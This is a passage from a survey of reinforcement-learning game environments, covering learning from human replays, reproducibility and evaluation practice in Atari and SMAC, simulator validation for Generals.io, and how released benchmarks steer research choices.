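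OpenAI ran this model over about 70,000 hours of video from the internet, then trained an agent to imitate the players using the estimated inputs. The agent could chop trees and make simple tools. After further training with RL, it crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while RL on a randomly initialized agent earned almost no reward. The result resembles AlphaStar's, and OpenAI likewise used a KL penalty to stop the agent from losing the skills it had learned by imitation.

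Newer work needs even fewer labels. Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent from 2025, trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the next frames from the current ones and the player's action, and then practises inside it instead of in the game. Dreamer 4 learned from OpenAI's contractor recordings. Its world model could learn the effects of actions from a small labelled part of the video and everything else from the rest. It became the first agent to mine diamonds without playing Minecraft during training, though it rarely succeeded. For NitroGen, released in December 2025, NVIDIA used videos by streamers who display their controller on the screen. Software read the buttons from the picture, producing 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games.

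Better methods for labelling public video with estimated inputs make private collections like General Intuition's somewhat less distinctive, since recorded inputs are their main advantage over public video. However, the estimates are probably least reliable in fast games, where a key or button press may have no visible effect for several frames.

### Faynt and 840,000 Melee replays

A small team can now complete every stage of AlphaStar's training with data from a fan community. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin et al., 2026) describes agents for Super Smash Bros. Melee, a Nintendo fighting game in which two players try to knock each other off a platform. Fans built Slippi, the software that records matches, and another enthusiast hosts a public collection of anonymised ranked games. Nintendo had no part in releasing the data. The team used 839,942 replays from the collection, all from players ranked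 Platinum or above.

The agents first learn by behaviour cloning to predict the next controller command, 60 times a second, from about four seconds of play. One network has 10 million parameters and the other has 75 million. To choose these sizes, Janati and colleagues trained twelve smaller runs and fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training examples $D$:

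$$\hat L = 0.643 + 0.102\left(\frac{N}{10^7}\right)^{-0.20} + 0.128\left(\frac{D}{10^8}\right)^{-0.49}.$$

The first term, 0.643, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited training. Even this ideal predictor would give the player's real command a geometric mean probability of about 53%, because people are not fully predictable. The last term shrinks faster than the middle one, so more training reduces the loss more than a larger network does.

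In the final runs, the formula underestimated both networks' losses by about 0.036, which is more than the predicted benefit of the larger network. It was more accurate about the difference between the two networks, predicting 0.031 when the actual difference was 0.032. The final runs used different data from the small ones, and the team had to use versions of both networks from before training became unstable.

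Lower prediction loss also didn't guarantee better play. After the first stage, the large network won 45.4% of a 152-game test against other programs. Janati and colleagues then gave both networks more and more examples from high-ranked winners, and also trained the small network to copy the large one's predictions. The small network now won 69.7%, although its loss over all players was slightly higher than the large one's had been. The most plausible explanation is that a network can lower its overall loss by predicting mediocre players well. When the team measured loss mainly on top-ranked winners, the order of the four networks matched their order by win rate. However, this comparison covers only four networks, and the team had used the same measure to select two of them.

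The Faynt team used RL as the last stage of training, on a single graphics processor. The small network's first run went badly, and it won none of 34 games against the strongest version of Slippi-AI, an existing Melee agent. In a second run, the team reduced the penalty for departing from human play from 0.1 to 0.003 and made several other changes, and the agent improved within hours. In AlphaStar, by contrast, adding such a penalty had made RL much more effective. The two results are compatible, since the penalty can preserve useful habits early in training and limit improvement later. But the Faynt team changed too much at once to show that weakening the penalty caused the improvement.

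Faynt's finished small network won 240 of 244 games against fourteen versions of Slippi-AI, with both sides playing the same character. Most of those opponents respond 21 or 24 frames late, more than a third of a second, to imitate human reactions. Faynt has no such delay, which is a large advantage in a fighting game. In a fairer test against a version of Slippi-AI without the delay, supplied privately by its developers, Faynt won all 68 games, compared with 23 of 68 before reinforcement learning. These results show that Faynt is better than Slippi-AI when neither has a reaction delay, but not how it would do against people if it had to react at human speed.

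During RL, the agent only played matches in which both sides used the character Fox. It can still play all 26 characters because it also learned from human replays, and it beat Slippi-AI with many characters it hadn't used in RL. RL with Fox seems to have taught it skills that carry over to the others.

### Human runs as starting points in Slay the Spire 2

*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) used human records without copying anyone's actions. The game is Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game in which the player climbs through about 50 floors, fighting monsters with a deck of cards and adding cards along the way. One attempt, called a run, takes several hundred decisions.

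The main AlphaDefect agents learned by reinforcement learning, without using human games. At the highest standard difficulty, they win 62% to 77% of runs without search, depending on the character. Human players who upload their runs to the fan site Spire Codex win 11% to 20%, though they range from beginners to experts.

The team tried adding human data to a separate version of the agent for one character, the Silent. Spire Codex's files list what the player gained and lost on each floor, but not every card played in a fight, so the team couldn't train the agent to copy how people fought. Instead, the team started from the deck and items at the end of each run and undid the changes floor by floor. This recovered 331,697 situations just before a fight from 25,711 runs. The agent started some of its practice from these situations and made its own choices from there, so it had to learn to use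 decks it would never have built.

Once the agent was strong enough, the team removed the human data and continued with RL alone. The final agent won 72.7% of runs, against 71.3% for the one that had never used human data, a difference well within the margin of error. Their styles of play also differed. The agent without human data rarely used "shivs", small knives that are one of the Silent's main strategies, because it had learned to win with poison and stopped exploring the alternative. The agent that had practised with human decks used both. Since the team trained each version only once and developed the human-data version on an earlier form of the system, luck or other changes could explain part of this difference.

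### When an agent needs human data

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known evidence that strong agents can do without human data. AlphaGo started from human games, but its successors learned from self-play alone and also mastered chess and shogi. OpenAI Five reached a professional level in Dota 2, a team battle game, without replays. In Melee, agents trained by reinforcement learning could compete with professionals as early as 2017. So the value of replays depends on the game and on what researchers want from the agent.

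The main consideration is whether an agent can make progress from its own early play. AlphaDefect's networks each needed 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions. In the test without human data, AlphaStar was still worse than the easiest bots after up to 10 billion steps. This difference must be partly due to the form of the two problems. AlphaDefect picks from a short list of legal moves and earns a small reward for every floor it climbs, while AlphaStar had to assemble each order from an enormous number of possibilities and could learn only from winning or losing.

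An agent trained without human data still depends on human knowledge. AlphaDefect's developers chose rewards for progress and had the game engine calculate the damage each card would do. When Chen and colleagues removed such calculations from one agent late in its training, its win rate fell by 8.3 percentage points. OpenAI Five also had rewards for intermediate achievements. A team with a fast simulator and good ideas about rewards can often do without replays, which help much more when a team has neither or can't run its agent through billions of practice decisions.

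Human data is also useful when an agent can win without it, because self-play settles on whatever wins and can leave out whole strategies that people enjoy or that a future opponent might use. AlphaStar's training used human strategies partly to make its agents practise against a wider range of opponents, and AlphaDefect's shivs suggest that the effect can last after the human data is gone.

Researchers need human replays when they are studying how people play. Self-play can find the best move in a chess position, but it doesn't show which mistake a player rated 1100 is likely to make.

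## What a shared environment does for reproducibility

The SC2LE paper's claim that everyone gets an identical copy of a game is an argument about reproducibility, a word researchers use in several senses. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines it in the narrowest sense, as re-running the original code and getting the original numbers. A second group may instead write its own code from the original paper's description and check whether it reaches the same finding, such as that one algorithm beats another. Very often, though, the second group runs only its own method and compares its score with the one the first group published.

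A shared environment helps most when a group writes new code. If two groups get different results on the same game, they can look for the cause in the algorithm or the training, because a difference between games can't explain it.

Re-running code also requires the agent's program, its settings and the right versions of every library. Even then the results may differ, because training depends on a *seed*, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists other causes, including the order in which an agent samples its stored experience and small variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

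A shared environment helps least with comparing published scores, although researchers use it most for this. Scores from two papers on the same game are comparable only if both groups trained for the same time, used the same settings and calculated the score in the same way.

### One emulator, many tests

By 2017, hundreds of papers had used ALE, the Atari interface. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how those papers tested their agents and found so many different procedures that direct comparisons were often misleading. For example, some papers ended a training game at the first lost life and others at "game over". Castro still found this difference in the default settings of Atari libraries in 2025.

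Researchers also measured training in different ways. The first ALE experiments trained every agent for a fixed number of games. In many Atari games a good player survives longer, so an agent that learned quickly also got more practice than other agents, which exaggerated its lead. Training every agent for the same number of frames avoids this problem.

Results also differ because teams choose the final score in different ways. Some tested the agent at the end of training. Others tested it at intervals and reported its best result, which favours unstable methods. In the shooting game Centipede, one algorithm that Machado and colleagues tried reached a high score early in training and then lost most of it, but a table of best results would show only the high score. The best of many noisy measurements is also too high on average, unless the team tests that version of the agent again.

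Researchers knew that these procedures differed, but repeating other people's experiments took a lot of computation, which they could avoid by copying numbers from earlier papers. A single training run on one game usually lasts 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed.

Experiments have since become more varied in length. Castro lists papers whose agents trained for anywhere from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms can change with training length. Researchers may also tune the older method in a comparison less carefully. The developers of the SimPLe algorithm reported that it beat Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, when agents had less than two hours of play to learn from. Another group then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger than SimPLe. Using the same games did not prevent the mistake, but it let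 the second group find it.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

The Atari console's lack of randomness was also a problem because an agent can get a high score by memorising one sequence of actions, without learning to respond to the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It stores the action sequences it has tried and the points each one earned, replays the best, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It needs only one attempt at a sequence to learn exactly how many points that sequence earns. In an earlier test under a different procedure, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

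The team's remedy, *sticky actions*, makes the joystick slightly unreliable. If the agent chooses action $a$ at frame $t$, the game carries out

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it carried out in the previous frame and $\varsigma$ is 0.25. A new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. A player who watches the screen would hardly notice. But a memorised sequence in which the agent changes its action 100 times has only about three chances in ten trillion of running exactly on time.

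The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

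The Brute beats DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but it loses most of its score in all five games when they are added, while DQN's scores barely change. The sample is small, but the gap is so large that more games would be unlikely to reverse it.

Starting each game with a random number of "do nothing" actions is an older and weaker remedy than sticky actions. It changes the starting point, but everything after that is still predictable, and in Freeway it has no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would prevent memorisation but can be unfair. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong jump takes the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can usually cancel a dangerous move by sending a different action in time. Machado and colleagues also considered environments such as StarCraft, where unpredictable delays between the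 agent and the game can prevent memorisation without any added rule. But those delays depend on the computer, so other groups would struggle to reproduce the results.

Researchers have widely adopted sticky actions, but often without the rest of the procedure. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) uses them by default and warns that results from agents given information about lost lives are not comparable with results from agents without it. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) follows the whole recommendation, with sticky actions at 0.25, games that end only at "game over" and all 18 joystick actions. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), most work with sticky actions gives the agent only the actions that have an effect in each game, which should make the task easier. Results from two papers that use sticky actions may therefore come from different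 tests.

### Seventy-five papers and one popular algorithm

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) had a chance to avoid these problems, since SMAC came with a common interface, reference algorithms and a recommended way of testing. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) checked how well this had worked. They read 75 cooperative MARL papers from 2016 to 2022, 37 of which used SMAC, and recorded by hand how each one tested its algorithms.

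The most popular algorithm in these papers was QMIX. In SMAC the whole team receives one reward, so each soldier has to work out how much its own action contributed. An older algorithm, VDN, estimates a value $Q_i$ for each soldier's action and assumes that the team's value is their sum:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_i Q_i.$$

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, as long as a higher value for one soldier never lowers the team's:

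$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every soldier } i.$$

Gorsane and colleagues collected the scores that different papers reported for QMIX on the same SMAC maps, and on several maps the scores differed wildly. They examined one map, MMM2, closely and found that the version of SMAC and the length of training explained part of the disagreement. But papers that matched on both still reported different scores, even after the team accounted for every other detail the papers gave. The remaining causes must be unreported details, such as small features of the code.

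New algorithms usually have to beat QMIX. If QMIX's score on a map depends on who runs it, a new method can look like an improvement merely because its developers ran a weak version of QMIX.

Many of the 75 papers lacked the information a reader would need to investigate.

| Detail | Papers without it |
|---|---|
| Number of training runs | 22 |
| Any measure of how much the runs varied | 26 |
| Public code | 39 |
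| Number of test games at each check | 49 |
| How often the team tested the agent during training | 55 |
| A statistical test | 74 |

A third of the papers therefore gave readers no way to judge whether a difference between two algorithms was larger than chance would produce. The two figures on testing during training may make the reporting look worse than it was, because regular tests are mainly a SMAC custom and some of the other papers may have had none to report.

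SMAC is the better environment, but it may have led researchers to repeat their training runs less. They usually trained each algorithm 10 to 20 times when they used the original StarCraft for similar battles, but settled on about five with SMAC. Gorsane and colleagues think this may be because SMAC takes more computing.

### How a choice of six maps erased a lead

SMAC has many maps, and most papers use only some of them. Gorsane and colleagues showed that this choice can change which algorithm looks better. They used data that Samvelyan and colleagues had published with the benchmark, from five runs of each of four algorithms on 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX was clearly better than VDN and learned faster, as Samvelyan and colleagues had reported. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in the papers they had read, QMIX's lead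 disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster.

There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14. A researcher who tries all the maps before deciding which to report has many sets to choose from, and may pick a favourable one without intending to mislead. The reanalysis shows that a reasonable-looking selection can change the conclusion. Castro found the same in Atari, where the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically with the set of games. The reanalysis does not show how often researchers select maps this way, or how many of the 3,003 sets would have hidden QMIX's lead, because the team presented only one set.

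Gorsane and colleagues recommend that environment designers name a compulsory set of maps and that researchers publish the results of every run. Samvelyan and colleagues' raw data made this reanalysis possible without retraining the agents.

### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap, worked through

Gorsane and colleagues also recommend a way of summarising results from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). Suppose a team trains an agent four times on each of two SMAC maps and gets these win rates (the numbers are invented):

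| Map | Results of the four runs |
|---|---|
| Hard | 0%, 40%, 50%, 60% |
| Easy | 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% |

The plain average of all eight is 61.25%, and it would be higher but for the one run that failed completely. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) leaves out the lowest quarter of the results (0% and 40%) and the highest quarter (90% and 100%), and averages the rest:

$$\frac{50 + 60 + 70 + 80}{4} = 65\%.$$

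A single outlier can't move the IQM far. The median also resists outliers, but here it depends on only two of the eight results, so it takes more runs to become reliable.

The next step is to estimate how much luck affected the 65%. The *bootstrap* does this by reusing the team's existing results. A computer picks four results at random from the hard map, putting each one back before picking the next, so the same result can come up more than once. It then does the same for the easy map. It might pick 40, 40, 50 and 60 from the hard map and 70, 70, 90 and 100 from the easy map, which gives an IQM of 62.5%. The computer repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these IQMs. This example is small enough to work through all 65,536 possible selections, and the range is 50% to 75%.

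A rival algorithm with an IQM of 70% on these maps would therefore look better in a table, but the difference could easily be luck. The bootstrap is *stratified* because it picks results separately from each map, so every selection has the same mix of results from easy and hard maps as the original.

The method can't make up for too few runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reports that with three runs per task, the bootstrap range is too narrow and so gives false confidence. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives a rough idea of how many runs are enough. Its developers trained agents with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated how far the 95% interval extended on either side of the average score. This distance was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds helped less on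 most tasks, although the number a task needs also depends on the algorithm.

The IQM also leaves out results that may matter. In the example it excludes the failed run, which anyone who needed a dependable agent would want to know about. It also tends to exclude the hardest tasks, where scores are lowest, even though a new method may have been designed for them. Castro advises researchers to rely less on any single summary and to analyse results game by game. That seems right for understanding an algorithm, though 57 separate Atari results are hard to take in without a summary.

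### Whether reporting has improved

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to the survey. The scores for QMIX still varied widely between papers, except on easy maps, and researchers were no more likely than before to report how much their runs varied. A fifth of the papers contained no explanation of how the results were combined. These papers came too early to test the recommendations, because Gorsane and colleagues had published them only in September 2022, when most of the researchers had probably finished their experiments.

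The evidence since then comes from individual papers, some of which are careful. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* reports interquartile means over 57 Atari games, and the CRAX developers use ten seeds in their main results. But in 2026 the AlphaDefect team trained each version of its Slay the Spire 2 agent only once, as groups with long training runs often do. Good methods are now easy to find and free to use, but it is unclear whether most researchers use them.

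Similar problems have appeared in research on agents built from language models. *PACE* (2026) cites an audit by Pattnayak and Bhatia, which found that 75% of 55 papers on language-model systems from 2022 to 2025 lacked controls for randomness. Language models now play Atari as well, under yet another procedure. *AtariBench* (2026) stops each game after 30 seconds because a cautious strategy can otherwise make a game, and so the test, much longer. With this limit, scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash varied much less from run to run on both games checked. The change is sensible, but it prevents direct comparison with earlier ALE results.

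Masters and Liu (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, propose publishing scores together with the full record of what the agent did and the rules used to score it. They document 37 cases in which reporting rules could change a result, such as the success rate or the cost, even though the agent's behaviour was the same. They tested the proposal on four partial public releases and could calculate results that the original reports did not include, much as Gorsane and colleagues did with the SMAC data.

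### Ten thousand replays as a test of a simulator

Games already produce full records as replays, which researchers can also use to check the environment itself. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players move armies around a grid and try to capture the opponent's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that ranked first on the game's public ladder for ten weeks in a row. The researchers trained it entirely in an open-source simulator they wrote, which can process over 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor.

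A rebuilt game is useful only if its rules match the original's. A Generals.io replay records the players' inputs, as a StarCraft II replay does, and the game has no randomness after the start. A correct simulator given those inputs must therefore produce the same board as the real game on every turn. Straka and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly chosen ranked two-player games in both their simulator and the game website's replay viewer, and compared each cell's owner and army size after every turn.

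The simulator matched all 10,000 games on all 3,884,961 turns. It accepted all 6.3 million recorded moves and, in each game that ended in a capture, produced the right winner on the right turn. The only difference came after the winning capture, when the website's program still gives the winner that turn's new soldiers. The result was the same for 1,000 team games and 1,000 free-for-all games.

This is a demanding test, because a small error in one rule would put the wrong number of soldiers somewhere, and the error would then grow. If the simulator failed in a share $p$ of such games, the chance of no failures in 10,000 games would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which is below 5% if $p$ is above about 0.03%.

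The calculation applies only to games like those in the sample. An agent might find situations that human players never reach, and the simulator could be wrong about those. Straka and colleagues reduced this worry by also replaying their agent's own ranked games, which all matched too. SMAClite also rebuilt part of a game, but its developers checked it more loosely, by comparing how well algorithms learned in the two versions.

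### Patches, withdrawn versions and computing costs

The Generals.io result holds for the version of the game that was live on 20 September 2026. The developers can change the rules at any time and already do for special events. On two weekends the ladder used maps with lookouts and tunnels, which the simulator's basic rules don't cover, so Straka and colleagues left those games out of the sample.

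An update like this affects the three kinds of reproducibility differently. Re-running old code requires the old version of the game. Researchers who write new code can use a later version, and if the finding still holds, that is stronger evidence than before. Comparing scores across versions is risky, as QMIX's results on MMM2 show. StarCraft II's recent change from 12 starting workers to eight probably makes scores on the full game from before and after the change incomparable.

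An open simulator solves part of the reproducibility problem, since anyone can keep a copy of the exact version used in a paper. But as the game people play is updated, it gradually diverges from that copy. This matters for claims about beating the best human players, but not for comparing two algorithms.

Reproducibility is more vulnerable when a game is closed. If Blizzard stopped distributing the Linux versions of StarCraft II, researchers who had kept a copy could perhaps continue privately, but they could not legally share it with newcomers, who would be unable to re-run any SMAC experiment or recover the game states from Blizzard's replays. Atari is much safer because its games will never get another update and the emulator is open source.

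Matches against people can't be repeated, because the players who faced AlphaStar in 2019 or the Generals.io agent in 2026 have since improved, stopped playing or learned from the experience. Straka and colleagues therefore published the replay files of all 1,147 ranked games their agent played in the two-month test, and saved the official rankings to the Internet Archive. Other researchers can check what happened even if the website disappears, but they can't run the same test on a new agent.

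Even when the exact environment is still available, few groups may have the resources to repeat the experiment. A standard Atari study with 57 games, five runs of each and 200 million frames per run amounts to 30 years of play for a single algorithm. Following Gorsane and colleagues' advice to use ten runs on all 14 original SMAC maps means training each algorithm 140 times, with a full commercial video game running in the background. Singh and colleagues expect simulators that run entirely on graphics processors to make such experiments feasible for more researchers.

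The Generals.io simulator is of this kind, but training the final agent still took four high-end processors a week, and the team trained it once. With all the supporting experiments, the project used about 3,550 processor-hours. A university group could probably find that much computing time for an important result, but not for routine checking. Repeating the test of the simulator takes much less computing time, since a laptop can compare all 10,000 replays in about 15 minutes.

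## How releases steer the choice of problems

The cost of experiments also affects which problems researchers choose to study. Some researchers argue that public releases steer the whole field in this way. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A ready environment makes some problems much cheaper to study and does nothing for others.
2. Reviewers, who decide which papers get published, expect results on benchmarks they know.
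3. Researchers therefore gather around the problems that somebody has released, even if other problems matter more.

The argument also needs evidence that a release can attract researchers for reasons unrelated to the importance of its problem. If people mostly released environments for important problems, both premises could be true and the easier experiments would still draw researchers to the right work.

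### Chess, the fruit fly of AI

Chess is the oldest example, although nobody had to release it. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on chess by calling it the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed in laboratories. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, asks why chess got this role when researchers had also tried checkers, Nim and Go. Part of the answer is that chess players had already built most of what a modern release contains: a notation that was easy to convert for a computer, records of past games, puzzles for testing a program, numerical ratings that showed improvement, and tournaments that programs could enter.

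Chess then narrowed the methods researchers used. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a method called minimax. A minimax program lists its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose the program is playing White and has two possible moves. Black's replies to the first lead to scores of 3 or −1 for White, and the replies to the second lead to 1 or 0. The program plays the second move because its worst outcome is 0, compared with −1 for the first.

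Shannon preferred chess programs that looked only at promising moves, as people do. But minimax programs were easy to write and improved as computers got faster, even without new ideas. After one won the first big computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the alternatives. In 1997 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing, they would have produced some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

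This history supports the premise about cost, though it can't show what researchers would have discovered if they had worked on Go instead. Chess also had other attractions. People regarded it as a sign of intelligence, American and Soviet programs played each other during the Cold War, and from 1980 there was a $100,000 prize for a program that could beat the world champion. Ensmenger blames minimax more than chess for the lack of new theory, and later events support that, because chess became useful to researchers again when they tried other methods. DeepMind used it to test learning from self-play, and Maia's developers used chess records to study human mistakes.

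### Why SMAC caught on

StarCraft II allows a closer comparison, because researchers have used the same engine for two very different problems. Vinyals and colleagues considered the full game the most interesting problem in their 2017 release. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) leaves out most of that game, and Samvelyan and colleagues state that they did not intend SMAC for training agents to play all of it. Yet SMAC probably became the most popular benchmark in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and about half the papers surveyed by Gorsane and colleagues used it.

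SMAC required much less computing than the full game. One training run took 8 to 16 hours on a consumer graphics card. At one card per run, five runs on each of the 14 maps take 560 to 1,120 hours, or roughly a week with five cards. A doctoral student could finish a SMAC experiment and have something to publish, whereas DeepMind's first agents for the full game had never won.

The task was also simpler. A SMAC agent chooses among at most 70 actions, and on some maps only seven, while the human-like interface to the full game offers about 100 million. SMAC uses the raw interface, so an agent receives distances and health as numbers and doesn't have to interpret a screen. It earns rewards for damage and kills as well as for winning, which gives it feedback throughout the battle.

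Samvelyan and colleagues also released PyMARL, a software package with five algorithms ready to run. QMIX won more than 95% of test battles on all five easy maps. On the five hardest, only QMIX made real progress, and only on two of them. A newcomer could check new code on an easy map and then try to improve on QMIX where it failed. In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit SMAC's simple design and modest computing needs with bringing more researchers into the field.

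Interest in cooperation between agents predates SMAC. Several groups were already training agents on StarCraft battles, using earlier interfaces or their own tasks. They included the six developers of QMIX, who all later helped build SMAC. The release gave this research a common benchmark, and the people who designed it had also developed its leading algorithm. This doesn't mean they tilted the benchmark in QMIX's favour, but they were not the outsiders who are supposed to set a game's difficulty.

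### Winning without seeing the battle

Researchers studied such battles because each soldier has to decide what to do from its own limited view. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether SMAC required this. They trained teams in which each agent chose its actions knowing only which soldier it was and how many time steps had passed. It couldn't see its enemies, its teammates or its own health.

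Blind agents trained with the MAPPO algorithm did as well as agents with normal observations on four maps. On several others they did worse but still won a fair share of battles. The team also tried QMIX on the maps where MAPPO's blind agents had not fully succeeded, and its blind agents did well on some of them. Blind agents failed with both algorithms on only four maps.

Blind agents can win because every battle on a SMAC map starts with the same units in about the same places, and the enemy follows a fixed script. The same orders at the same moments therefore produce nearly the same battle. In 2017, two years before SMAC appeared, Machado and colleagues used the Brute to demonstrate this weakness in Atari.

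A second experiment supported the same conclusion. Ellis and colleagues trained another network to reproduce QMIX's estimates of the team's value with every detail of the battle hidden, so it had to rely on the time step. Its error was usually 5% to 10% of the average estimate and peaked at about 15%.

These findings change what several years of results mean, but don't make them worthless. Agents with normal observations did better overall, so agents trained with the published algorithms were not necessarily ignoring their observations. The blind agents also benefited from a training algorithm that could still use full information about the battlefield, as is normal in SMAC. Discovering a winning sequence of actions for a whole team is difficult, and SMAC scores measure how well an algorithm does it. But on most maps a high win rate is poor evidence that agents can cooperate when each knows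 something the others don't, which was the main reason to care about the problem.

SMAC therefore supports the steering argument in an unexpected way. Researchers chose a problem that matters for teams of robots or self-driving cars, but the released environment posed an easier one, and few people noticed the difference for about three years.

### Successors that stay with StarCraft

Ellis and colleagues fixed the weakness by giving each battle randomly chosen units and starting positions. Blind agents couldn't learn to win on any of the new maps. The standard algorithms won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal, and very few when they had 20 units against 23. The team trained each algorithm only three times, so small differences between the algorithms' results mean little.

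Two successors from 2025 address other complaints. In *HLSMAC*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected that SMAC tests the control of individual soldiers but hardly any strategy. They designed 12 scenarios around the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military ruses, and tested 21 algorithms on them. In one scenario, 14 enemy units attack the agents' base while the agents' seven soldiers are too far away to save it. If the soldiers threaten the enemy's base instead, the attackers turn back to defend it. The faster attackers arrive first, so the soldiers can defeat them a few at a time.

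Agents that always face the same scripted enemy can learn to exploit its weaknesses, and they often do badly against other opponents. In *StarCraft+*, Li and colleagues had a learning algorithm control each side. Two algorithms can train against each other, or one can face a mixture of opponents.

Both releases correct real faults, though HLSMAC may introduce a new one. Its designers expect most methods to fail unless they follow the intended stratagem, and the enemy responds to preset triggers. A high score could therefore mean that an agent found the stratagem by chance and memorised it. Running the blind-agent test on HLSMAC would be an easy way to check.

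Eight years after Blizzard's release, these researchers were still building on it, in large part because new environments take a long time to create. Hong and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck for the field. They saved time by using the existing interface and map editor, and by cutting pieces of terrain from official StarCraft II maps. MARL researchers had alternatives, including the card game Hanabi and a football simulator from Google, but according to Ellis and colleagues, each lacked something that SMAC offered, such as larger teams or hidden information. They recommend testing on several benchmarks, which would make a fault in any one of them less damaging.

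### Reviewers and the benchmark lottery

The premise about reviewers rests mostly on researchers' experience. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write that almost everyone in machine learning will at some point have a reviewer complain that a method was not tested on a certain dataset or did not beat the best score. Oriol Vinyals, who had led the StarCraft II work at DeepMind, was a co-author.

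For firmer evidence, the team checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations and found that every one used GLUE, a set of language tests. This shows that the convention was strong, but not that reviewers enforced it, since the researchers may have thought GLUE was a good test. Some language-processing conferences have told reviewers that failing to beat the best score is not a valid reason to reject a paper, probably because reviewers were rejecting papers for this.

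If everyone uses the same tests, the choice of tests helps decide which methods succeed. Dehghani and colleagues call this a "lottery" and measured it by recalculating rankings with different sets of tasks. SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE, has eight tasks, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them. They ranked about 55 models on each set of four, and six different models came first on at least one set. The top three also differed across almost all the sets.

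They did the same with a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning that includes 46 Atari games. They compared the ranking of seven methods on each game with their ranking on all the games together, using Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The average was about 0.49. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so a typical game agrees with the overall ranking on about 16 pairs and disagrees on five.

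Such disagreements matter more once researchers build on the winner. They tune it, share its code and discover tricks that suit the benchmark, so a new approach has to compete with years of improvements. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this favours Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and that other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged different designs. Their argument is plausible for small differences between models, but it is a weak explanation for the overall success of Transformers, which have since done well on a wide range of tasks that nobody chose with GLUE in mind.

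### Who uses which datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured whether machine learning was gathering around fewer datasets. They used Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets papers used, and analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If $x_i$ is the number of times researchers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses, then

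$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, if papers used a task's four datasets 12, 5, 2 and 1 times, the coefficient would be 0.60. The median for real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The increase was weaker in language processing, and its size there depended on the statistical model.

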